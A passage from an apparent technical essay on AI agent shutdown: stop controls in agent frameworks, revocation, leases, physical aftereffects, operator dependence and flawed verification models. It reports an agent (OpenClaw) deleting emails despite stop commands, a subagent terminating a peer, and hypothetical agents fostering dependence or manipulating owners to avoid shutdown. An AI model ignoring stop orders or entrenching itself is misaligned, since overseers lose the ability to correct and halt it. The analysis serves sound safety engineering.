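| Codex CLI | Sends an interrupt to the task's terminal session | Nothing in the five test runs |
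| Gemini CLI | Has no stop tool, only a list | Background processes |
| A2A | Attempts to cancel one task at a time | That task if the attempt fails, and all others |
| AutoGen | Cancels asynchronous tools and kills code executors | Synchronous tools and the current message |
| CrewAI | Has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations | Work within those limits |

Two tools with the same purpose can behave differently after a stop because one is asynchronous and the other synchronous. An asynchronous tool regularly returns control to the framework, which can then cancel it. A synchronous tool runs until it finishes, often on a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt. Khan tested six frameworks with small scripted workflows, using no language model, and recorded when each effect happened. In the five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread could complete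 its action after the framework had reported to the caller that the run was over. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even an asynchronous tool did this.

Timeouts also varied. In three of the frameworks, an action could take effect after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected the use of its built-in timeout on synchronous tools, so engineers at least know that the guarantee isn't available. Khan ranks late effects from cancellations and timeouts below failures of approval gates, because each late effect involves a single action already in progress. That seems right when the action is sending a duplicate email, but less so at the plant, where it could be opening a valve.

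Khan collected 13 direct incidents of failed stop controls from users' public reports, two of which concern cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop when cancelled, and in the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its cancellation or timeout. Khan treats the collection as a lower bound, since people may not notice or report a late effect.

In a better-known incident from February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, it tried to delete emails despite instructions to seek approval and repeated commands to stop. Yue wrote that it stopped only after "I killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That worked because the agent's work was happening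 on the host. The incident isn't evidence of work surviving a halt, because the agent was still running when it ignored the commands.

### Passing the stop signal on

The agent's work can continue only if some process or service carries it out and the receiver, such as a bank or valve, accepts the request. Engineers can try to stop every process and service that might carry out the work, or they can make the receivers reject the requests.

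One way to stop the helpers is for each agent to pass the stop signal to everything it started. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a parent must stop its children and wait for them to finish before it exits. At the plant, this would stop the helper, but it would also change the shutdown theorem. The agent could guarantee to halt within one second because it depended on nothing else. If the helper needs 20 seconds to finish a step, the agent must either halt late or leave the helper running. An agent that is killed abruptly can't pass on the signal at all. *AgentEvolver* also acknowledges that someone still has to check uncertain outside effects after an interruption, such as whether a payment request got through.

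Stopping a subagent also requires the authority to do so. In Cai and colleagues' model, an agent can by default terminate its direct children, and the main agent can terminate any agent. Once the main agent has halted, no remaining agent has authority over its direct children, so someone or something outside the tree of agents, such as the operator or the operating system, needs the power to stop them. On one computer, the engineers could run the agent and its helpers in a container, an isolated environment whose processes all end when the container is stopped. The power to stop subagents also needs limits, since Cai and colleagues showed that a subagent in OpenClaw could terminate another subagent that it hadn't started.

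If the signal doesn't arrive, time limits can still stop the subagents. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework that, by default, allows three levels of subagents and gives each one half of its parent's time limit. Suppose an agent with an eight-minute limit starts a subagent just before halting, and each subagent starts the next just before its own time runs out. The three could run for four minutes, two minutes and one minute, so if nothing else stopped them, the work could continue for seven minutes after the agent halted.

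### Keeping a register of everything started

A stop signal passed from parent to child won't reach the payment. The engineers could instead require the agent to keep a register of everything it starts or sends: the helper, the nightly filter job, the payment, the tokens and the notes. Shutdown would then mean dealing with every entry.

Zhu and Wang's protocol does something similar for authority. A central ledger stops issuing new permissions under the agent's original grant. Each receiving service then installs a "fence" and refuses any new action that relies on the old grant. It also accounts for what it accepted earlier. Finally, a checker matches messages sent against messages received, rejected or expired.

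This matching is necessary because true reports from separate services can together lead to a false conclusion. One service might report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message. Another might report that nothing has come in just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true when made, but an action is still pending.

The protocol returns one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause a new action, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If the bank provides no way to check or block the scheduled payment, the result is insufficient evidence, which is more useful to an operator than a message saying "stopped". In Zhu and Wang's tests, three runs that relied on cancellation or on the ledger alone let an already scheduled action go ahead. Two runs with fences rejected it, as did one test of a restart and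 one of an out-of-date process. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they check the protocol's logic, but not whether banks would cooperate.

The guarantee also assumes that the register covers every service the agent's authority can reach. If the agent has a second bank account that nobody registered, the proof can succeed even though a payment from that account is still pending. The register is therefore part of the environment model and has the same weakness as a model that leaves out the tank.

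A complete register is harder to keep when other organisations are involved. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that several organisations share. In a shared system, no organisation can control the whole system alone. The plant can shut down its own helper, but if the helper has given work to a supplier's agent, the plant may only be able to ask the supplier to stop that agent.

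### Revoking permission

Revocation makes receivers refuse a credential, so it can work even if the helper ignores every stop signal. But the agent may have already used a token to create other tokens, or to authorise a job that never checks the token again. If the bank checks the agent's authority only when it accepts the payment instruction at 9 a.m., revoking the token at 5.31 p.m. has no effect, whereas a second check at 6 p.m. would lead it to refuse the payment. The environment model therefore has to include when each receiver checks the credential.

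Revocation can also stop too much, for example if the helper works for the maintenance manager as well as the agent. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a particular link in the chain of delegation, so that a worker with another valid source of authority stays active. Revoking either the agent's link or the manager's therefore leaves the helper active, but revoking both must stop it. Software that worked out the two revocations separately and combined the results would wrongly leave the helper active.

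*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) considers agents that can replace or copy themselves or return to an earlier version. It cites earlier work showing that correct revocation may depend on the history of who received authority, not just on who can use it now. For example, if the engineers restore a backup of the helper made before the revocation, its old permissions shouldn't come back.

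A revocation message also has to reach the device that enforces it. If the valve controller checks permissions against its own saved list and loses its network connection, it may keep accepting the helper's commands long after the operator has revoked the helper's permissions.

### Permissions that expire

A lease avoids this problem because the permission expires unless somebody renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers. A lease sets a deadline for one permission, as a finite-horizon deployment does for the whole agent, but the agent can keep renewing the lease for as long as the agent runs.

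Suppose the agent halts at time 0 and is the only one that can renew its permissions. Permission i lasts for at most L_i after each renewal. The last renewal was no later than time 0, so permission i expires no later than L_i. If receivers refuse expired permissions, they accept nothing under any of them after

L_max = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

If the valve permission at the plant lasts one minute, the bank permission five and the helper's permission to order supplies ten, all authority expires within ten minutes of the halt. The leases run down at the same time, so the bound is the longest lease rather than their sum of sixteen minutes.

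This changes if the helper can grant permissions of its own. Just before its ten-minute permission expires, it could give a subagent another ten, extending the authority to twenty. A longer chain of subagents would extend it further, and if the helper could renew its own permission, there would be no limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) restores the bound with a rule that a delegated permission may not end later than the permission it came from, so the helper can still delegate at the last moment but gains no extra time by doing so.

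The calculation also assumes accurate clocks. If a receiver's clock may be wrong by up to ε, it may accept an expired permission for that much longer. And if a request can take up to D to complete once the receiver has accepted it, the last authorised action finishes no later than

L_max + ε + D.

With a clock error of 5 seconds and requests that take up to 30 seconds, the plant's bound becomes 10 minutes and 35 seconds. For the scheduled payment, D would be nine hours if the bank checked permission only when it accepted the instruction. A short lease would then provide very little protection, so the bank would have to check again when it makes the payment.

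Deochake's system is one way this could work for large groups of agents. A parent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still active. A subagent must include a heartbeat whenever it authenticates, and the receiver rejects any heartbeat older than W_max. If the parent signs a heartbeat every Δh, the zombie window is at most W_max + Δh + ε. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds, 90 times shorter than with a one-hour token. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, stopping the parent ended their access within the bound.

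Most of that ninetyfold improvement comes from the shorter lifetime, 40 seconds instead of an hour. An ordinary token that lasted 40 seconds would give a similar bound. The advantage of heartbeats is that the receiver can check them with a saved public key and its own clock, without contacting a central server. The guarantee holds only if the parent's signing key stays secret, because a thief could use it to sign new heartbeats after the parent had stopped.

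Receivers must also enforce the expiry. A helper that already has direct electrical control of a valve doesn't need to authenticate, so its lease makes no difference. For software, Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the late effects in Khan's tests and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't stop an action that takes another route. It also can't stop the use of permissions that the agent delegated outside the register, or a new agent that follows the note about opening the valve at dawn, because the new agent acts under its own lease.

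Leases can also cause harm when nothing has gone wrong with the agent. As Deochake points out, a receiver can't distinguish a parent that has stopped from one that has lost its connection, so a network failure ends the subagents' access too. A lease could even cause the flood. If the helper was going to close the valve 14 minutes after the halt, but its permission to operate the valve expires after 10, the valve controller will refuse the command that would have prevented the flood. The engineers might give the helper a longer permission that covers only closing valves. The helper would then keep some authority for longer, but it couldn't use the extra time to open anything.

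Even a perfectly enforced lease doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, which is why Zhu and Wang exclude rollback and physical consequences from their guarantee. If the bank has paid the supplier, ending the lease doesn't return the money. If the valve stays where the last command left it, it doesn't close when the agent's permission expires. Water could still be flowing into the tank ten minutes after the halt, even if nothing at the plant has authority to act.

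## Physical processes and people that depend on the agent

Revoking the agent's permissions doesn't stop the water, because the valve has already carried out the command to open. To predict what happens next, an environment model has to describe how the plant changes when it receives no more commands. Engineers often write this as

dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state of the plant, such as its water levels and pressures, u is the agent's current command, and w is whatever everyone else is doing. The left-hand side is the rate at which the state changes. When the agent halts, u becomes the null action, but the state keeps changing unless the plant is at rest, for example because every valve is closed and nobody is drawing water.

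### Why the plant doesn't stand still

When a moving object stops, its energy has to go somewhere. A car moving at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Water in a pipe also has momentum. Suppose the plant's intake pipe is 600 metres long and the water in it moves at 1 metre per second. If a valve at the end closes suddenly, the pressure there rises by water density × pressure-wave speed × flow speed, or roughly 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, which is 12 times atmospheric pressure. The pressure wave takes one second to travel up the pipe and back, and closing the valve in less time than that produces the full rise. An agent that slams the valve shut to meet its one-second deadline could burst the pipe.

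Other processes go wrong because they need constant adjustment. Suppose the agent has set a pump to deliver 50 litres a minute to a village, which is what the village is using when the agent halts. In the evening, demand rises to 60 litres a minute. Without the agent to speed up the pump, the village's reservoir loses 10 litres a minute, and a reserve of 600 litres is gone in an hour. This shortage isn't a post-halt effect in the strict sense, because no earlier action of the agent caused the rise in demand, so an engineer who looks only for things that the agent set in motion would miss it.

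People also keep acting after the agent halts, often because of something it told them. A maintenance worker might be standing in a drained channel because the agent's timetable shows it staying dry until four o'clock. If the agent halts and someone who hasn't seen the timetable starts running the plant, the worker is in danger even though every valve was in a safe position when the agent halted.

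### Decay heat in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear reactors are a well-known example of a machine that stays dangerous after a successful shutdown. A reactor gets most of its heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and can end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, and control rods have no effect on this decay heat.

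Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives typical decay heat as about 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, falling to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. The last column below shows how much water at 100 °C this heat could boil away, at 2.26 megajoules per kilogram, if the reactor had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat.

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled away per hour |
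|---|---|---|
| None | 70 megawatts | 112 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 20 megawatts | 32 tonnes |
| 1 day | 10 megawatts | 16 tonnes |

The figures depend on how long the reactor has run and at what power, and some estimates for the first day are as low as 0.4%. Even 0.4% would boil away more than 6 tonnes of water an hour.

The decline is also very slow. In a common approximation, the heat is proportional to t^(−0.2), where t is the time since shutdown. Since 32^0.2 = 2, the heat halves only when t is 32 times as large. A reactor producing 20 megawatts after an hour would still produce 10 after 32 hours and 5 after six weeks, although the heat falls faster if the reactor hasn't been running for long. The process has no definite end, so a guarantee about a stopped reactor has to specify a time horizon.

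### A successful shutdown at Fukushima

Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, sensors detected the shaking and the three reactors shut down automatically, as designed. A theorem stating that an earthquake signal ends the chain reaction would have held.

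The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power supply, so emergency diesel generators started to run the cooling. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami that reached 14 to 15 metres came over a seawall built for 5.5 metres. It disabled all but one of the generators, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power. In Units 1, 2 and 4 it also flooded the batteries or their connections. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors.

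Unit 1 had a cooling system, called an isolation condenser, that didn't need a pump to circulate the water. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes under cold water and ran back by gravity. Shortly before the wave arrived, the operators had correctly followed procedure and closed a valve to stop the condenser because it was cooling the reactor too quickly. They expected to start it again. When they could reopen the outer valves more than two hours later, the condenser still didn't work. The IAEA infers that other valves inside the containment vessel, which were designed to close if they lost control power, had closed.

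A default that protects against one danger can make another worse. Closing is a reasonable default for a valve meant to seal off a reactor, but here it also shut off the cooling.

The operators had fire engines that could pump water into the reactors, but only at pressures below 8 bar. That evening Unit 1 was still at about 70 bar, and the equipment for lowering the pressure needed the power that the plant had lost. So the operators had a substitute for the cooling system but couldn't use it until the pressure fell.

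The fuel in Units 1 to 3 melted and their containment vessels failed, releasing radioactive material. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Unit 4 was already shut down before the earthquake, but it still needed cooling because its storage pool held more than 1,300 used fuel assemblies.

### Halting and reaching a safe state

The IAEA lists three safety functions that a nuclear plant must maintain: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. Its design principles therefore cover more than stopping the reactor. After an accident, safety systems should bring the plant first to a "controlled state" and then to a "safe shutdown state", while keeping at least one barrier around the radioactive material. At Fukushima Daiichi, the chain reaction was controlled in all six units, but Units 1 to 3 lost the other two functions. On 16 December 2011,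 nine months after the chain reactions in those three units stopped, Japan's government announced that they had reached a "cold shutdown state", a term it had to define specially for this plant.

The same distinction can be made precise for any agent. A state is safe over a horizon T if nothing unacceptable happens within time T once the agent sends only the null action, whatever the other people and machines in the environment model do. The engineers then have to prove both that the agent halts and that the plant is in a safe state when the agent halts.

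By this definition, the water plant with its valve open is in a safe state over 15 minutes but not over an hour. If the valve is closed and doesn't leak, the state is safe over any horizon, considering only the tank.

Some systems can be safe only with outside help. If the isolation condenser in Unit 1 had been running normally, its water would have lasted eight hours. The plant's batteries were also meant to last eight hours without other power. The designers were therefore relying on people to restore power or bring water within that time. This can be a good assumption, but it belongs in the environment model because the safe state ends when the assumption fails.

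The time needed to reach a safe state also matters. The agent at the water plant may need only five seconds to close a valve, whereas software flying an aircraft may be half an hour from a runway. Halting the aircraft software immediately is dangerous unless a pilot or a fallback controller (a simpler trusted system) takes over.

### Passive and passive friendly safety

A wheeled robot seems to have an easy safe state, because it can brake and stand still. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues examined how much safety stopping provides when other things are moving. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous physical motion.

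One property they proved is *passive safety*, which requires only that the robot be stationary at any collision. In symbols, if the robot's speed isn't zero, then its distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. The robot can always brake. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V))

where v is the robot's speed, b its guaranteed braking, A its maximum acceleration, ε the longest time it can take to make its next decision, and V the maximum speed of an obstacle. The term v²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance, and Vv/b is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the delay ε, during which the robot might still be accelerating, and for the extra braking this makes necessary.

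Suppose the robot and the obstacle both move at 1 metre a second, A and b are both 1 metre per second squared, and ε is 0.05 seconds. The required distance is then 0.5 + 1 + 0.2025, or about 1.70 metres. (The paper's own table gives 0.61 metres for this case, but that is the distance for an obstacle that doesn't move.)

The proof's only assumption about obstacles is that they never move faster than V. They can turn or change speed at any moment, and can even head straight for the robot. Passive safety is a weak requirement because no robot can prevent a collision with an obstacle that chases it into a corner.

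Once the robot has stopped, though, it satisfies passive safety whatever happens to it. It could pull out in front of a cyclist, stop, and let the cyclist crash into it. Mitsch and colleagues describe this as letting the robot "go kamikaze". If every moving thing followed passive safety, there would be no collisions, but a cyclist who is already too close to stop in time can't follow it.

*Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave others room to stop. It adds two terms to the required distance:

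V²/(2b₀) + τV

Here b₀ is the least braking an obstacle is capable of, and τ is the longest it takes to react. If b₀ is 1 metre per second squared and τ is half a second, the extra distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, which brings the total to about 2.70 metres. In the worst case, the robot and the obstacle use up 1.70 metres while the robot stops. The obstacle then travels half a metre before it reacts and another half metre while it brakes.

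This guarantee needs a richer environment model because it depends on how well other people can brake and how quickly they react. Even then, the theorem shows only that, whatever the robot does, an obstacle has at least one course of action that avoids hitting the stopped robot. A driver who is looking at a phone might not take it. Rain can also invalidate the guarantee by reducing b₀, even though the robot's program hasn't changed.

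Mitsch and colleagues leave V and the other limits as symbols, so the theorem holds for any values, but a large V makes the robot hard to use. For a car moving at 10 metres a second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, among vehicles that can reach 15 metres a second, the first two terms alone come to 10 + 30 = 40 metres. The car would have to stay that far from anything that might turn towards it at full speed, so it could rarely accelerate in ordinary traffic. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that other drivers stay in their lanes, but the proof then depends on those drivers doing so.

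### Robotaxis that moved again and robotaxis that stayed put

A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how hard it is to choose a final action for a driverless car. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise said in its recall of the software that the system had mistaken the crash for a side collision, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

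The robotaxi violated passive safety when it first hit the woman, since it was still moving. Even a car that followed the rule of Mitsch and colleagues exactly could do this without contradicting their theorem, if its engineers chose V for people on foot, because a person just hit by another car can move much faster than a walking pedestrian. The robotaxi's second movement is harder to excuse, because it had stopped, and staying stopped would have satisfied passive safety however wrong its model of the crash was. It started moving again because its software treated the side of the road as safer than the middle.

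On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

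Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car on an ordinary day, but it can leave cars standing in the road when many ask at once. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, a single car gets its answer in a few seconds, but the last of 100 cars asking at the same moment waits ten minutes. A proof about one car would not account for this delay, which the other cars cause, if its environment model included the assumption that help always comes promptly.

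The cars blocking the intersections would also satisfy both safety properties that Mitsch and colleagues proved, as long as they left others enough room to brake. Obstruction isn't a harm under either property. But the same paper also proves that a robot can get across an intersection, and that proof has to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because a vehicle parked in the middle could block the robot forever. A robotaxi that halts in an intersection breaks this assumption for the vehicles around it. Its own safety proof still holds, but the proof of getting across no longer applies to those vehicles, including an ambulance stuck behind it.

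No fixed final action would have suited both incidents. The car needed to stay where it was when a person was under it, but to pull over when it was blocking a junction. To choose correctly, the car needs to know what is around it, and that knowledge is most likely to be wrong or late during a collision or a citywide power cut.

### When people can no longer do without the agent

When a taxi stops running, its passengers usually lose a few minutes because they can take another one. Stopping an agent is far more disruptive if nobody else can do its work. An agent can therefore become so useful that people hesitate to stop it, even if it obeys every stop request.

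Suppose that in the water plant's first month with the agent, two operators still know how to run the plant by hand and can take over in half an hour. Each hour with nobody in control costs the village €100, so stopping the agent costs €50. Three years later, both operators have retired, the manuals describe valves the plant no longer has, and a contractor would need 48 hours to take over. Stopping the agent now costs €4,800. In both cases, the agent runs the same program and halts within one second.

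The stop switch becomes less useful as stopping the agent becomes more expensive. If an alarm suggests that the agent might be about to cause €10,000 of damage, stopping it in the first month costs €50 and is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 0.5%. After three years, stopping it costs €4,800, so the chance must be above 48%. An operator who then thinks the chance is one in three has good reason to leave a possibly faulty agent running, even though it would obey an order to stop.

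A plant can come to depend on an agent without anyone intending it. An agent that benefits from staying in operation might look for work that is hard to hand back, but the plant's owner might equally have let the operators go to save their salaries. Carey and Everitt define their conditions by what the agent does and what follows from it, whatever its intentions, so the same test applies in both cases. The plant could fail that test because of a staffing decision. An environment model that includes only the equipment would not predict this failure, because what changed was people's knowledge of how to run the plant.

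The caution condition, which requires shutdown to have non-negative expected value, rules out the worst kinds of dependence. But it may allow a lot of dependence if the agent has done a lot of good. Suppose the agent has saved the village €20,000 over the three years, and the utility function counts those savings. Shutting it down then leaves the village with 20,000 − 4,800 = €15,200, so the agent satisfies the condition. The savings don't change the operator's decision about the alarm, though, because the village keeps them whether or not the agent stops. Stopping the agent still costs €4,800, and the threshold is still 48%.

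Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap for manipulation. An agent that did enough good, for example by curing cancer, could meet all their conditions and still manipulate people into giving it more computing power. The water-plant agent could likewise persuade the owner to close the manual control room while cutting the village's bills.

The owner could address the dependence directly by limiting how long it may take someone else to assume control. If the limit is two hours, a stop costs at most €200 and the operator's threshold is 2%. Meeting the limit requires paying people who can run the plant, keeping the manuals up to date and having staff take over regularly, including when equipment has failed. The IAEA found that the operators at Fukushima had not trained for the simultaneous loss of power and cooling at several reactors, and had no instructions for losing both AC power and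 batteries. They improvised courageously, but the fuel in Unit 1 had been heating up since before the wave arrived.

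## How a wrong environment model lets a faulty system pass

An engineer who knows that an environment model leaves out a plant's tank can see that proofs based on the model don't cover floods. A model that includes the tank but excludes the situations in which it would overflow is more dangerous, because it can be used to prove that an agent never floods the plant even if the agent does.

A faulty system can pass because a safety proof shows only that a claim holds in every run the model allows. Removing runs from the model never makes a true claim false, and it makes a false claim true if it removes every run that violates the claim. For example, if one run in a thousand ends with a wet floor, the claim "the floor stays dry" is false. An assumption that excludes that run makes the claim provable, even if the run can happen at the real plant.

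In the extreme case, a proof succeeds because the event that triggers the requirement never occurs in the model. Logicians call this vacuous truth. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgment follows every request, which holds in any system without requests. Similarly, "the agent halts within one second of every stop signal" holds in a model without stop signals, even for an agent that can't halt.

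Engineers can unintentionally create a wrong environment model while repairing failed proofs. Many failures are spurious, meaning the tool has found a run that couldn't really happen, so the engineer adds an assumption to exclude it. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) automated this step in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*. Their tool searches for conditions on a component's inputs under which the component meets its requirement. It succeeded for 31 of the 32 combinations of requirements and input patterns they tried, including some for the program that controls which way a small satellite points.

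Gaaloul and colleagues call an assumption "sound" if the component meets its requirement under that assumption. An assumption that excluded every input would be sound, so they also look for assumptions that exclude as few inputs as possible. But even the least restrictive sound assumption may be false, so someone still has to check that the rest of the satellite keeps the inputs within the limits it assumes.

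### Tests that discard runs

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe two modelling errors that let a faulty controller pass. Their example is a self-driving car that has to stop before an obstacle. The model is a loop, and each cycle has four steps:

1. The environment picks a position for the obstacle.
2. An ordinary driving program requests an acceleration.
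3. A safety controller approves the request or replaces it with hard braking.
4. The car moves according to the laws of physics, for at most the length of one cycle.

In steps 1 and 2, the model can pick any number, which is then tested. If the number fails, the logic discards the entire run, so the theorem covers only runs that pass every test. Modellers use these tests to state their assumptions. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since no controller can keep a fast car from hitting an obstacle that appears one metre in front of it.

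The loop can repeat any number of times, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after each cycle and implies the safety requirement. The simplest candidate here is "the car has not passed the obstacle".

### An obstacle that keeps moving away

Selvaraj and colleagues first assume that the distance to the obstacle is always at least the car's braking distance, v²/(2b). This assumption seems to exclude only situations in which a crash is unavoidable.

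The controller in this model is faulty. It approves a request if the car can't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, even at full acceleration, but it doesn't check whether the car could still stop after that.

Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the assumption puts the obstacle at least 40 metres ahead. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the maximum acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the controller requires only 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres, so it lets the car drive on. If the obstacle is exactly 40 metres ahead, the car is 38 metres from it one cycle later and can no longer stop in time.

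But the environment now picks a position again, which has to pass the same test. Runs in which the obstacle stayed in place fail the test, so the logic discards them. In every remaining run the obstacle is again at least 40 metres ahead, and the same thing happens in the next cycle.

The proof therefore succeeds. At any speed above about 1.1 metres a second, the assumption leaves more room than the controller requires, so in the model it never brakes. At lower speeds it sometimes brakes, and the assumption ensures that it has room to stop. On a real road, where a stationary obstacle stays put, the controller would first brake about 2 metres from it. Even with emergency braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 19 metres a second.

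Selvaraj and colleagues say that such a controller "exploits" a "friendly" environment. The error is easy to miss because the assumption is reasonable when an obstacle first appears. After that, the distance to the obstacle depends on the controller's actions. If the controller uses up the braking room, the assumption becomes false, and the logic discards the run as if the environment had caused the failure. Checking the assumption while the car is driving wouldn't help, because the check would fail only after the controller had made its mistake.

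To rule this out, the modeller first states how the obstacle can really move from one cycle to the next. Selvaraj and colleagues write this as a relation R, and in the example R allows the obstacle to stay where it is or move further away. They then require that

ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩(e = e₁)

Here ζ is the loop invariant, s is the state of the car, e is the obstacle's current position and e₁ is its next one. The right-hand side means that the environment step can pick e₁. So whenever the invariant holds, the model must allow every next position that R allows. By Theorem 1, if this condition holds and every cycle preserves the invariant, the invariant is strong enough to prevent the controller from exploiting the environment.

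The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" doesn't meet the condition. A car 38 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second satisfies the invariant, but the model doesn't allow the obstacle to stay where it is. A stronger invariant, "the car can still stop before the obstacle", meets the condition. The faulty controller doesn't preserve this invariant, so the proof now fails. Selvaraj and colleagues then prove the safety of a corrected controller, which also leaves room to stop after the next cycle. At 20 metres a second, it lets the car drive on only if the obstacle is at least 2.01 + 20.2²/10 ≈ 42.8 metres away.

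### A controller that never has to act

The other error comes from assuming too much about the driving program. Selvaraj and colleagues keep the same faulty controller and add an assumption that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. The obstacle is always at least one braking distance away, so the car can't reach it whatever the safety controller does, and the proof would succeed even if the controller were deleted from the model.

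The car starts at rest, when its braking distance is zero, so under this assumption the driving program can never request acceleration. The car therefore stays parked in every run of the model and never hits an obstacle.

To expose the error, Selvaraj and colleagues look for a situation in which the controller is needed. Theorem 2 requires a state that satisfies the invariant, from which the environment and the driving program can make choices that would break it, and in which the car's motion alone doesn't restore it. If such a state exists, the controller is "challenged", meaning that the proof would fail without it. They point out that proving only that at least one run passes every test and ends safely doesn't expose the error, because the over-restricted model has such runs too.

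Modellers need both conditions, because the model with the moving obstacle passes the test of deleting the controller. Without a controller, a parked car could accelerate into an obstacle in front of it, so the proof fails, as the test requires. The controller is needed at walking pace, but it may still be unsafe at 20 metres a second.

The two theorems also leave some errors undetected. The modeller chooses R, and if R allows the obstacle only to stay or move away, the first condition can hold even though lorries reverse on real roads. The second condition needs only one challenging state, which might never occur. For example, suppose an engineer combines the corrected controller with the assumption that keeps the car parked. A car moving at 20 metres a second, exactly 40 metres from the obstacle, satisfies the stronger invariant and needs the controller. Both conditions therefore hold,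 even though the parked car never reaches that state.

### How often this happens in practice

Mistakes of this kind occur in working projects. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 proofs from 24 open-source projects. A language model flagged suspicious properties, and one of the researchers reviewed them. The researchers found errors in the statements of 35 proofs, and in 11 of these the error was in the conditions that decide which runs the proof covers.

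One of these proofs is about a Rust library called x86_64. It was supposed to cover all ordinary memory addresses and leave out special ones that should make the program stop with an error. The programmer had marked an address as special if it was "not A or not B", where A and B are two different addresses. Every address differs from at least one of them, so this condition marked all addresses as special, and the proof passed without covering any.

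The researchers found errors in 35 of 2,005 proofs, a reassuring rate of under 2%, but they were looking for statements that differed from what the programmer apparently meant. That search could miss a false assumption that expresses exactly what the programmer meant.

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found a milder case in FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. A proof about incoming network packets fixed the packet length at an invalid value, so it covered only 10.76% of the code. Measuring coverage would have revealed this error but not the problem with the moving obstacle, because the controller's braking code does run in that model at low speeds.

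### Where verified systems have failed

A well-known study looked for faults in complete systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months on IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep several computers in agreement. They read the code and tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

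| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could accept any program if the prover crashed |
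| The protocols by which the computers agree | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, though three prototypes are a small sample.

Many of the other bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server relied on a single network read to return a whole request, and it crashed when only part of one had arrived. If the water plant's agent had the same fault, it could crash or miss a stop signal that arrived in two pieces. A proof that models every message as arriving whole would not reveal the fault.

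Fonseca and colleagues also tested IronFleet's specification by disabling the code that prevents IronFleet from carrying out a repeated request twice. They changed seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover repeated requests and that the program built on top of IronFleet could handle them. That choice is defensible, but a user who expected each request to take effect exactly once would have been wrong to rely on the proof.

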